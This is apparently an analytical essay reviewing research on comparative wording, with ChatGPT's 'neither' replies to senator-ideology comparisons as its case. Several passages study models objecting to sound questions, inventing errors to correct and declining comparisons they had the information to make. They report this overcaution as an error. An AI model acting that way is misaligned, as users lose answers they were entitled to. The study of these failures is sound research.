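The reply "Neither, because both are conservative Republicans" looks very much like a judgment about whether each politician is liberal. But a model that only sorts people into categories would also answer "both" when asked which of two conservatives is more conservative, and Wu and colleagues don't report replies like that. If ChatGPT was answering the easier question of who belongs to the category instead of comparing the politicians, it seems to have done so only when the answer to that question was "neither".

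An error about meaning doesn't have this problem. If ChatGPT takes "more conservative" to require that the winner be conservative, two conservative Republicans meet the requirement, so the comparison can go ahead. A cooperative objection also fits, because the matching wording leaves nothing to object to. The known replies don't favour either explanation, and both could be described as ChatGPT acting *as if* the question had a false presupposition. "Presupposition failure" may therefore fairly describe ChatGPT's behaviour, even though it misdescribes the question.

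### The two-Democrats test

All these explanations assume that the problem arose because the adjective didn't fit the senators. Testing "more conservative" on two Democrats, which was not done, would check that assumption.

| Cause of the problem | Two Republicans, "more liberal" | Two Democrats, "more liberal" | Two Democrats, "more conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" is hard to compare for any pair | "Neither" | "Neither" | A name |
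| "Liberal" is hard to compare for Republicans only | "Neither" | A name | A name |
| The adjective doesn't match the pair | "Neither" | A name | "Neither" |

The 2023 study already counts against the first row, because Wu and colleagues mention no difficulty with pairs of Democrats. The other two rows differ only in the last column.

The middle row is a serious possibility. American journalists often write about conservative Democrats such as Manchin, and now have less reason to write about liberal Republicans. A model trained on their articles would have seen "more conservative" applied to Democrats many times, so it might easily answer which of two Democrats is more conservative but have trouble with which of two Republicans is more liberal.

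A proper test would ask which senator is more liberal, and separately which is more conservative, for every pair of Democrats and every pair of Republicans. It would then compare the rate of "neither" replies in each group, since ChatGPT gave such replies "often" but not always. The comparison should also account for how far apart the senators are, because any model may reply "neither" more often about a close pair. Testing a current model would show whether that model has the problem, but not what caused the replies in 2023.

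Two pairs of senators could show whether a mismatch depends on a senator's party or on the senator's views. According to Wu and colleagues, Collins and Lisa Murkowski are Republicans who describe themselves as pro-choice, and Bob Casey and Manchin are Democrats who describe themselves as pro-life. If the mismatch depends on party, a model should say "neither" when asked which of Collins and Murkowski is more pro-choice and when asked which of Casey and Manchin is more pro-life. If it depends on views, the model should name a senator both times.

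Whichever adjective fails to get a name, adding one sentence to the question would help to identify the reason. The questioner could first say that both senators are conservative and that the question is only about which of them is closer to the liberal end. If the model had answered "neither" to correct a misunderstanding, it should now give a name, because there is nothing left to correct. It should still answer "neither" if it applies "more liberal" only to liberals and the question still ends with those words.

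## How the direction of a question affects comparisons by people and by models

"Which senator is more liberal?" and "Which senator is more conservative?" ask for the same information about a pair, but people don't find them equally easy. They take longer to compare two items when the adjective doesn't match the items, and some changes of wording also alter their answers. Small language models have a related weakness, even when comparing things as easy to measure as rivers and buildings.

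### The semantic congruity effect

People can usually pick the smaller of two small things, such as an ant and a bee, more quickly than they can pick the larger. With two large things, such as a pig and a cow, they are quicker to pick the larger. Psychologists call this the *semantic congruity effect*. For the ant and the bee, "smaller" is the matching wording and "larger" is the mismatched wording.

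One explanation is that the adjective gives people a reference point. Someone asked for the larger of two cities thinks of a very large city and compares both with it, while someone asked for the smaller starts from a small one. Cities near the reference point are easier to tell apart. *Time to Decide?* (Frosch, McCloy and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with German cities ranked by population. Hamburg is second and Munich third, so counting from Berlin, the largest, their ranks have a ratio of 2 to 3. Düsseldorf and Bremen are ninth and tenth, a ratio of 9 to 10, so they seem much more alike. If people count back from Duisburg, in eleventh place, Düsseldorf and Bremen become the easier pair to tell apart.

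The same arithmetic works for politicians. Suppose two conservative senators score +0.4 and +0.8 on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), like DW-NOMINATE's. The second senator is about 1.3 times as far from the liberal end as the first (1.8 versus 1.4), while the first is three times as far from the conservative end as the second (0.6 versus 0.2). Anyone who judged senators by these ratios would find it easier to say which one is more conservative than which one is more liberal.

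### When the instruction depends on the pair

Wu and colleagues chose the adjective based on the pair. Leth-Steensen, Petrusic and Shaki (2014) gave people a similar rule in *Enhancing semantic congruity effects with category-contingent comparative judgments*. Nineteen students at Carleton University in Canada compared the sizes of animals from memory. Both animals in a pair always came from the same group, either the small animals (ant, bee and bat) or the large ones (dog, pig and cow).

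Just before the two names appeared, the students saw an ordinary instruction, "Larger" or "Smaller", on half of the trials and a rule on the other half. Under the rule "Small-smaller but large-larger", they had to pick the smaller animal if both were small and the larger if both were large, so the question always matched the animals' size. The rule "Small-larger but large-smaller" reversed this, so the question never matched. In a second experiment, 18 students did the same task with short and long lines, some of which differed by only a pixel or two.

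| Task | Ordinary instruction | Rule that depends on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,448 ms, 3.0% errors | 2,330 ms, 4.0% errors |
| Lines | 1,938 ms, 30.9% errors | 3,065 ms, 34.1% errors |

The rules slowed the students down, since they had to decide whether a pair was small or large before they knew what to look for. Under the ordinary instructions for animals, students were slower on mismatched questions than on matching ones, and the rules made this congruity effect much larger. With practice, the extra time added by the rules fell from 1,111 ms in the first block of trials to 716 ms in the sixth, but the congruity effect didn't shrink reliably.

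Leth-Steensen and colleagues argue that this counts against the reference-point explanation. If that explanation were right, students who have just classified an ant and a bee as small should already be thinking of small animals, whether they then have to pick the smaller or the larger one. The congruity effect should therefore have disappeared under the rules, or at least not have grown.

They prefer the idea that people gather evidence in many small steps and answer when they have enough. A mismatch slows each step. A complicated instruction also slows each step, because people have to keep recalling it, so a mismatch causes a longer delay when the instruction is complicated. In one version of the theory, the instructions "larger" and "smaller" compete with each other, and noticing that both animals are small strengthens "smaller" and interferes with "larger". This is the closest human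 parallel to ChatGPT's reply that neither senator was liberal, because in both cases knowledge about the category interferes with a comparison.

Another theory is that people first label the ant "very small" and the bee "small". They can pick the smaller one from these labels, but to pick the larger one they have to translate them into labels for large things, which takes time. ChatGPT would have had to make a similar translation to get from "Cruz is more conservative" to "Cornyn is more liberal". Leth-Steensen and colleagues think this theory can explain their results only with an extra assumption, for example that remembering the rule slows the translation.

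Whichever theory is correct, the students answered the mismatched questions, though more slowly, and their answers about animals were nearly always right. They had only two buttons, however, so they could not reply that neither an ant nor a bee is large.

The slower times under the rules are also not evidence against wording that varies with the pair. The 2,330 ms figure averages the rule that always produced a matching question and the rule that always produced a mismatched one. Wu and colleagues applied their rule themselves, before ChatGPT saw the question, so ChatGPT was more like a student who sees the single word "Smaller" followed by "ant" and "bee".

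The congruity effect doesn't always occur. In the line experiment, it appeared only when the researchers used the rules. With the plain instructions "Longer" and "Shorter", they found no statistically reliable effect.

### From slower answers to different ones

The students in these experiments knew the animals' sizes or could see the lines. Frosch and colleagues tested whether the congruity effect also occurs when people are largely guessing, which is closer to the situation of someone comparing two obscure senators.

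The experiments relied on people's tendency to assume that a city they have heard of is bigger than one they haven't. People should therefore compare two familiar names as they would two large items, and two unfamiliar names as they would two small ones. In one experiment, 40 volunteers picked the largest or smallest of three cities. In another, 35 volunteers picked the richest or poorest of three people from a British newspaper's list of the wealthiest. Afterwards, the volunteers marked the names they had recognized.

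As predicted, people picked the largest or richest faster when they recognized all three names, and the smallest or poorest faster when they recognized none. Two of the four differences just missed statistical significance, but the overall pattern was clear in both experiments.

A third experiment used pairs of Canadian cities, and each participant got only one of the two questions. The average times for the 70 people in the analysis were:

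| Question | Recognized both cities | Recognized neither |
|---|---|---|
| Which is larger? | 1,365 ms | 1,460 ms |
| Which is smaller? | 1,677 ms | 1,552 ms |

The mismatch slowed people's answers by about a tenth of a second. Some of that delay could reflect the time people need to recognize a name, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

For building a scale, participants' choices matter more than their response times. When participants recognized only one of the two cities, those asked which was larger chose the familiar city 85% of the time, while those asked which was smaller chose the unfamiliar city only 73% of the time. If the two questions were interchangeable, these figures should have been about the same.

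The Bradley-Terry model converts these percentages into distances on a scale. At 85%, the odds are about 5.7 to 1, which puts the familiar city ln 5.7, or about 1.7, above the unfamiliar one. At 73%, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the gap is only 1.0. Both groups put the cities in the same order, but a scale built from the "smaller" answers would place them closer together. The two wordings in the senator study could have similarly spread one party's senators farther apart relative to the other's.

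A language model that answers with only a name does about the same amount of computation whichever adjective is in the question, so the congruity effect should not appear as a delay. If mismatched wording makes the comparison harder for a model, the difficulty has to appear in the answers, as more errors, more variation between runs, or replies that name neither politician.

### Changing the subject of the comparison

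Survey researchers have found much bigger effects from a different change of wording, asking people to compare A with B instead of B with A. Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) reported four studies of this change in *Asking comparative questions*. When respondents were asked to compare traffic with industry, 45% said that traffic was the larger source of air pollution, but only 24% did when asked to compare industry with traffic.

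This isn't a reversal of the question, because the adjective stays the same. What changes is the *subject* of the comparison, the item that the question is about. The other item, the *referent*, serves as the standard. Changing the subject isn't quite an order swap either, since a writer can move the subject to the end of a sentence without turning it into the standard. If Ed Markey is more liberal than Cory Booker, the possibilities look like this:

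| Question | Change from the first question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Markey more liberal than Booker, or less? | None | More |
| Compared with Booker, is Markey more liberal or less? | Word order | More |
| Is Booker more liberal than Markey, or less? | Subject | Less |
| Is Markey more conservative than Booker, or less? | Adjective | Less |

*Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison* (Wänke, 1996) tested word order and the choice of subject separately. Changing which item was the subject of the comparison affected people's judgments even when the subject came last, and word order had no systematic effect of its own.

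The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people consider North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. He proposed that people start with the features of the subject and check whether the referent shares them, so features that only the referent has get less attention. Wänke (1993) applies this to newspapers and television in *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt das Ergebnis von Vergleichsurteilen*, an article in German on comparative survey questions. Someone who starts from newspapers thinks of detailed reports and a variety of writers, both strengths of newspapers, while someone who starts from television thinks of pictures. In a survey of 415 households in Mannheim, 32% preferred the coverage in newspapers when the question compared newspapers with television, and 23% when it compared television with newspapers.

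Other differences were larger. When the answer options compared tennis with football, 65% of respondents found football more exciting, but only 15% did when the options compared football with tennis. Being the subject made football look worse, whereas it had made newspapers look better. Wänke expected the direction of the effect to depend on whether the subject's distinctive features are good or bad, and tested this with two imaginary clothing shops. People compared the shops on a scale from 1 to 11, where high numbers favoured shop A. Those who had read mostly good things about the shops gave an average of 6.2 when A was the subject and 4.8 when B was. For those who had read mostly bad things, the averages were 5.5 and 6.1, respectively.

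Wänke warns against averaging the results of asking people to compare tennis and football in both directions, because the average would suggest that they find the two sports about equally exciting, and neither group of respondents said so. Asking people to compare "BMW and Mercedes" without naming a subject doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since they may start from whichever brand they know better.

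Wu and colleagues used this neutral form, asking "Which senator is more liberal" followed by two names. Neither senator is the standard for the other, so the survey results don't show that the answers Wu and colleagues got depended on a choice of subject. The survey results would be more relevant to a study that asked "Is Cornyn more liberal than Cruz?" A researcher who switched to that form to avoid "neither" replies would have to choose which senator to make the subject, and that choice can change the result, at least when people are answering.

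### Negative wording and missing answers

When a reply was "neither", Wu and colleagues had no winner for that comparison. Surveys have a similar problem when respondents choose "no opinion", and survey researchers have asked whether negative wording makes that answer more common. People generally take longer to understand a negative sentence than a positive one, so one could reasonably expect more of them to give up.

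An experiment during the Dutch municipal elections of March 2014 tested positive and negative wording in an online guide that matched voters in Utrecht with parties. Researchers reworded 16 of the guide's 30 statements and analysed the responses of 31,112 users. Overall, positive and negative statements got about the same share of "no opinion" answers, but the effect depended on the type of negative wording. Statements with an explicit "not", such as one that the city cannot cut spending on social work, made "no opinion" about 5% more likely than their positive versions did. When the negative version instead used a negative verb, such as "abolish" in place of "keep", "no opinion" was about 14% more likely with the positive version. These are relative differences, and both effects were small.

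The researchers suggest that the negative verbs might have clearer meanings. They also noticed that the statements with more "no opinion" answers, whether positive or negative, described the existing situation, such as keeping a permit rather than abolishing it. Their data can't separate these explanations because every negative verb described a change and every explicit "not" described the existing situation.

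These were statements to agree or disagree with, so they don't test comparisons directly, and "no opinion" is a weaker reply than "neither". But the results give a reason not to assume that the grammatically negative wording is the one that produces non-answers. How a wording relates to what people already know may matter more. Only that kind of explanation could apply to "liberal" and "conservative", since neither word is clearly the negative one.

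### The question Hopkins and Noel put to party activists

The closest human equivalent of the ChatGPT study is a set of three surveys of political activists conducted in 2016. In *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"*, Hopkins and Noel (2022) used these surveys to collect 9,030 pairwise comparisons of US senators. They chose activists as the people most likely to see ideological differences within a party. Like Wu and colleagues, they used the Bradley-Terry model.

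The polling company YouGov, which ran the surveys, reports the question as "Which of these two politicians is more liberal/conservative?" The slash could mean that each activist saw both adjectives, or only one, chosen at random or according to the politicians' party. If some activists saw "more liberal" and others saw "more conservative" for the same two Republicans, the surveys contain the human version of the missing test. If everyone saw both words, people could avoid any mismatch by answering in whichever direction seemed natural.

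Many of the pairs suited such a test. In 2016, Republican activists compared all the Republican senators plus the ten most conservative Democrats and independents, and Democratic activists compared the Democratic senators plus the ten most liberal Republicans. A fourth survey, in 2021, asked activists from both parties about every senator and 14 other well-known politicians.

In 2016, activists said they didn't know one or both of the senators in 40% of the pairs, and the researchers left those pairs out. In its account, YouGov doesn't mention anyone objecting that neither politician was liberal, or any option for saying so.

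The activists produced a scale on which the parties overlap, as they do on the scale from ChatGPT's answers. Joe Manchin and two other Democrats came out to the right of Susan Collins. The activists also considered Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse, two Republicans who had opposed Donald Trump, much more moderate than Ted Cruz, although their voting records were about as conservative as his. So even people who follow politics closely don't use "conservative" to mean only a position on policy. Someone who takes it to mean loyalty to Trump might not treat "more liberal" as the exact opposite of "more conservative", so reversing the question could change the order of two Republicans because of what the words mean to that person rather than because of grammar.

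### Asking models for the larger or the smaller item

Heights and populations avoid that complication, because "taller" and "shorter" are opposite directions on one scale. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements to test when language models rely on facts they have learned and when they rely on superficial clues. The study covered ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

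The comparisons covered ten quantities, including the lengths of rivers, the heights of buildings, the populations of countries and the hotness of chilli peppers. Each pair of items appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the item with more of the quantity and three for the item with less, and each wording appeared with the names in both orders. The researchers also asked the models for the numbers themselves, such as the length of each river in kilometres.

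Models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller item than when asked for the larger. A model that could retrieve both numbers and compare them would do equally well in both directions. The gap shrank as the models got bigger, and it was negligible for Qwen3-32B, one of the two largest. Rewording the question without changing its direction usually didn't change the answer.

The models had often given numbers that implied the right answer. On average, the order based on a model's own numbers was considerably more accurate than its direct comparisons. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT was asked which of two Republicans was more liberal.

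Lehmann and colleagues link this to what other researchers call the *reversal curse*, in which a language model that has learned from its training text that A is B may be unable to say that B is A. Articles that call Cruz more conservative than Cornyn are probably easier to find than articles that call Cornyn more liberal than Cruz. If a model can't infer one statement from the other, it has less relevant information for answering the mismatched question. This could explain a wrong answer or a guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why ChatGPT said "neither".

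### What an average over all pairs can hide

A lower score for "smaller" questions isn't a semantic congruity effect. The congruity effect depends on the pair, so "smaller" should be the better question for two small items. Lehmann and colleagues report the gap as an average over all their pairs, and an average can look the same whether or not there is a congruity effect. Suppose that a model had these accuracies:

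| Pair | Which is larger? | Which is smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Two large items | 90% | 70% |
| Two small items | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

The averages show no gap, although the wording matters a great deal for every pair. The negligible gap for Qwen3-32B could in principle result from a pattern like this, but it could equally mean that the model handles both adjectives well for all pairs.

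The comparisons needed to find out may already exist. The researchers sorted the items for each quantity by size, split them into a lower and an upper half, and compared every item with one partner from each half, so about half of the comparisons are between two items from the same half. Since the code is public, somebody could repeat the tests and report the accuracy for small pairs and large pairs separately. But the shorter half of a list of famous buildings may still be mostly tall buildings. Chilli peppers might be easier to use, because some are mild by any standard.

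The study contains some indirect evidence about "neither" replies. Many of its questions have the same mismatch as "Which of these two Republicans is more liberal?", such as "Which pepper is milder?" asked about two very hot peppers. The researchers' software looked for the name of one of the two items and recorded a failure if it couldn't find a clear choice, so it would probably have counted "neither" as a failure. Failures were rare. When the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first, the average failure rate ranged from zero to 5.5%, depending on the model.

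Mistral Small 3, one of the ten models, is also one of the three that Wu used to compare federal agencies, and it failed on only about 0.1% of the comparisons. So this model, at least, doesn't generally refuse to compare two things when the adjective fits neither. But the instructions told the models to reply with only the name of the correct item, which could have suppressed objections, as the fixed answers could have in Di Leo and colleagues' study.

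### Order, fame and word associations

Lehmann and colleagues examined three things the models might have relied on instead of comparing numbers: which item the prompt named first, which was more popular on Wikipedia and related sites, and which had a name more closely associated with words like "longest" than with words like "shortest". They measured the name associations using a separate set of word statistics, so those results are only a rough guide to what each model had learned.

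These clues are often correct, so it is hard to tell whether a model is using them. Mount Everest, for example, is both the highest mountain and the most famous. The researchers selected comparisons in which each clue pointed to the right answer half the time and varied independently of the others. They then calculated a *risk ratio* for each clue, which is the model's accuracy when the clue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the clue points to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the clue makes no difference to accuracy.

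| Clue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Strongest of the three for every model; almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word associations | About 1.05 to 1.15 |

The figure for Qwen3-1.7B means it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position that suited the model. The comparable ratio for the models' own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In most of the small and medium-sized models, accuracy depended more on the order of the names than on whether the model's own numbers were right.

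The researchers didn't calculate a risk ratio for the adjective, so the study doesn't show whether reversing the question matters more or less than swapping the names. Di Leo and colleagues found that reversing the question changed the scores more than swapping the names did, although they swapped the names in only half of the pairs.

Associations between names and adjectives affected these models' choices only slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT replied "neither" because it rarely saw Cornyn's name near the word "liberal" and so couldn't call him "more liberal". But associations may matter more for politicians than for rivers and mountains, because "liberal" and "conservative" also name political groups, and the association between Republican senators and "conservative" is probably much stronger than any between a river and "long".

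Superficial clues are likely to cause the most errors when the two politicians are ideologically close. The larger models in the study tended to follow their own numbers when the two numbers were far apart, and were more likely to follow the clues when the numbers were close together. The smallest models showed little of this difference. In a Bradley-Terry scale, a bias that affects only close pairs could distort the distances between politicians in the same party without changing the order of the parties.

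Fame could have this effect if a model named the better-known senator whenever it found a pair difficult. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, it would call famous Democrats "more liberal" and famous Republicans "more conservative", so the best-known senators in both parties would look more extreme than they are. Whether any model does this with politicians is an open question. The popularity effect that Lehmann and colleagues found may not carry over, because it was a tendency to assume that famous things are bigger, and ideology has no obvious "bigger" end.

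Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before they answered raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and their answers agreed more often with their own numbers. But in many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Similarly, a model's explanation that both senators are conservative might justify an answer of "neither" that it had already chosen.

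The models in this study were also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the trend with size suggests that the leading models would show little or no overall gap between "larger" and "smaller". That trend may not carry over to ideology, and Lehmann and colleagues give the same caution about qualities that aren't numerical. Every mountain has a height, so "Which mountain is lower?" is a reasonable question even about two peaks in the Himalayas. When asked "Which senator is more liberal?", a model has to decide whether the question makes sense for that pair before it can pick a name.

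## When models accept or reject what a question assumes

A model may accept a false assumption in a question. For example, when asked how power plants store electric current, it may describe a mechanism, even though power plants don't store current. It may also make the opposite mistake and object to a question that has nothing wrong with it.

| | The model answers | The model objects |
|---|---|---|
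| The question assumes something false | Accepts a false assumption | Right response |
| The question is sound | Right response | Rejects a sound question |

The linguistic evidence suggests that "more liberal" doesn't presuppose that either senator is liberal. If so, ChatGPT's "neither" replies belong in the bottom right of the table. Anyone who thinks the question does presuppose that at least one senator is liberal would put them in the top right and count them as a success.

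Some replies partly accept and partly reject what a question assumes. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models responded to false statements in five languages. When the user was looking for information, 29% of the replies mixed objections with praise or agreement. A reply about two senators can likewise object to the word "liberal" and still name one of them.

Research has concentrated on the first error, because a model that goes along with false beliefs can reinforce them. Some tests contain only faulty questions. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, describes one called BullshitBench on its website. Its 100 questions use real technical terms but make no sense. Models clearly objected to between 2% (GPT-4o-mini) and 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of them. But a model that objected to every question, reasonable or not, would score 100%, so the test can't detect the error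 that ChatGPT seems to have made.

### False presuppositions in real questions

Questions that researchers invent to contain false presuppositions may not resemble the ones people ask. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) therefore collected 8,466 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most popular reply and judged whether the person replying had identified a false presupposition. A third annotator settled disagreements. About a quarter of the questions had a false presupposition.

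Some of these assumptions are easy to find in the wording, as with the question about stored current. Others have to be inferred from what the person must have been thinking. Someone asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, and the top reply was that the blocks aren't very strong. The question doesn't mention the strength of the blocks, but nobody would ask it without assuming they are hard to break.

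Yu and colleagues can include such cases because they use a looser definition of presupposition than Strawson's. They count what a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept, whether or not particular words require it. Under this definition, whether a question presupposes something false can depend on who asks it. A user who believes that Ted Cruz or John Cornyn is a liberal, and asks which of them is more liberal, presupposes something false. Wu and colleagues asked the same question without that belief. ChatGPT received only the wording of the question, so it could not tell which kind of person was asking.

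People can't always tell what a question assumes either. One person asked how executives manage to sit on the boards of several large companies, and the top reply explained that boards meet only occasionally. Annotators found it hard to say whether the person had assumed that a board seat takes a lot of time or just wanted to know how the arrangement works.

### Reasoning and the strength of the phrasing

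Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice a false assumption. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to the models in five ways. The mildest was a neutral question. The second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third assumed that evidence for it existed. The fourth was a request for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth was a demand for one with citations.

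Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of about 400 replies. The table gives the share of correct replies, averaged over the five phrasings, first with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and then with it on.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% → 75% | 45% → 58% |
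| Qwen 3 8B | 77% → 70% | 55% → 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% → 77% | 60% → 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% → 74% | 63% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 83% | 72% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% → 86% | 69% → 74% |

Overall, reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% with the strongest phrasing. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 of the failures and found that the models had often expressed doubt while reasoning, then assembled evidence for the claim anyway.

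The column for true claims matters more here because it bears on the second error. Qwen 3 8B got better at challenging false claims and worse at accepting true ones, as would happen if reasoning had only made it more inclined to disagree. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The column is only a rough guide, though, because a neutral reply to a true claim also counted as wrong.

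Phrasing may matter for the senators too. The question "Which senator is more liberal" expresses no belief about either person, so it puts little pressure on a model to agree. If the pattern for claims carries over, a user who confidently called one of two Republicans the more liberal might get fewer objections than Wu and colleagues did.

Newer models still miss many false assumptions. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a large-print book when the catalogue doesn't list print size. On average, the models noticed the problem in 52% of cases, and GPT-5.5 noticed it in 60%. When a model noticed a problem, it could usually identify the cause.

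### Whether a model can tell which questions are sound

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence in its answer could reveal faulty questions. Wagner measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. The test covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions from CREPE.

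Wagner reports the results as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a signal separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the model was less confident about a randomly chosen faulty question than about a randomly chosen sound one. A signal no better than chance gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

Signals based on answer confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.58, even after Wagner trained a classifier on them. The models answered faulty questions with about the same confidence as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise worked somewhat better for four of them, which scored 0.64 to 0.67, but the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing the question, did best, at 0.69 to 0.78. The activations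 therefore contained some information about the faulty questions that didn't show in the models' answers.

Wagner then told two of the models to briefly point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. The test used 120 faulty and 120 sound questions. A third arrangement gave the instruction only for the roughly 35% of questions that looked most suspicious based on the models' internal activations.

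| When the model got the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B objected to | Qwen2.5-7B objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% of faulty, 0% of sound | 0% of faulty, 0% of sound |
| For every question | 74% of faulty, 57% of sound | 76% of faulty, 78% of sound |
| For suspicious questions only | 42% of faulty, 14% of sound | 41% of faulty, 16% of sound |

The instruction made both models object far more often, but Qwen was just as likely to object when a question's premise was true. Llama made up errors to correct, for example by denying that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Wagner attributes this to the instruction changing a model's threshold for objecting without improving its ability to recognize a false premise.

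The harm from unjustified objections depends on how many of the questions are sound. If a quarter of them make a false assumption, as in CREPE, Llama would object correctly to about 19 questions out of 100 and wrongly to about 43. Questions about pairs of senators are an extreme case. If it makes sense to ask which of two senators is more liberal, nearly every question has an answer, so nearly every objection is a mistake.

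### What checking does to ordinary questions

A more careful approach is to list a question's assumptions, check each one, and answer only if all are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several versions of this approach with simpler methods, using faulty and sound questions from four collections. One collection has artificial questions, such as in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Another, Cancer-Myth, has questions that cancer patients and their families might ask.

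The results below are the share of replies from Google's Gemini 3 Flash that got the top score on Cancer-Myth when the model had no reference material to consult. To get the top score, a reply had to fully correct any false assumption in the question or, if the question was sound, answer it normally without raising unnecessary doubts.

| Method | Faulty questions | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|
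| Just answer | 29% | 100% |
| List the presuppositions and check each | 57% | 63% |
| First ask whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Use a prompt optimized on faulty questions | 97% | 21% |
| Use a prompt optimized on both kinds | 50% | 96% |

The third method corrected nearly all the false assumptions but spoiled the answers to nearly all the sound questions. Testing it only on faulty questions would have hidden this problem. The same trade-off appeared in almost every setting Wang and colleagues tried, though its size varied. When Gemini answered real search-engine queries, listing and checking the presuppositions reduced the share of top scores on sound questions only from 97% to 91%.

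To judge the overall effect, they needed to know how common faulty questions are. They labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false presupposition in about 13. Out of 100 questions with that mix, and with the success rates in the table, Gemini would deal fully with about 91 if it just answered, and with about 16 if it first asked itself whether there was a false assumption. The second method would come out ahead only if more than 60% of the questions were faulty. (This counts both errors as equally bad. In medicine, a false belief that goes uncorrected could do more damage than an unnecessary objection, and patients may hold false beliefs more often than the people in WildChat.)

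Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step. To rule out a badly made list of presuppositions as the cause, they gave the models a list that people had written and asked whether each presupposition was true. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini correctly rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On the artificial questions, it accepted 74% of the true ones, or 76% when it could search the web. The models tended to treat a statement as false when they couldn't confirm it.

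This can't be what went wrong with the senators. ChatGPT said "neither" because both were conservative Republicans, which was true. If it did anything like listing the question's assumptions and checking them, it checked correctly but had listed an assumption the question doesn't make ("one of these senators is a liberal"). Better fact-checking would then not change the "neither" replies.

A model could acquire a habit like this through training. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on faulty questions about cancer, mixed with sound questions from a general science test. Afterwards it objected to every sound question about cancer that they tried. The topic alone predicted which training questions called for an objection, so the model didn't have to learn to look for false assumptions. ChatGPT might have picked up a similar shortcut if questions linking Republicans with the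 word "liberal" were usually mistaken in its training data, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### How unusual the "neither" replies are

Models seldom reject sound questions when they aren't told to look for errors. Wagner's two models never did. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. It refused 0.7% of 150 answerable questions and confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) found that models that can process images "corrected" about 1% of conversation turns in which the user had made no mistake.

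It is therefore surprising that ChatGPT "often" replied "neither" to the senator question. A general readiness to object probably doesn't explain this, because models of its generation mostly erred by failing to object. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, clearly objected to only 12% of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. Something about this kind of question must have prompted the replies.

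However, the low rates come from questions that are plainly sound. "Which senator is more liberal?", asked about two conservatives, looks a lot like a question with a false presupposition, even if it isn't one. A fairer comparison would use sound questions that resemble faulty ones, such as which of two short men is taller or which of two cold cities is warmer. None of these studies reports results for such questions.

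### Consequences for comparisons

The closest evidence on comparisons comes from Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models a list of someone's preferences and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. Sometimes the list implied the answer. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In other cases, no chain of preferences connected the two items, so the correct reply was that the list didn't settle the question.

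The models erred in both directions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give an answer when there was none, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model tended to stop searching too early and answer that the items could not be compared, even when a chain existed. This second error resembles the "neither" reply, because the model rejected a comparison it had enough information to make.

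Hosseini and colleagues also tried multiple-choice versions of the questions, with an option for "not enough information". This helped Gemini recognize the pairs that had no answer, but it led Claude to wrongly choose that option for pairs that did have one.

Together, these findings suggest that a model told to challenge false assumptions while comparing politicians would probably give more "neither" replies, perhaps including some for pairs that had caused no trouble before. No study here tests such an instruction on politicians, and Wagner used small models and questions that were not comparisons.

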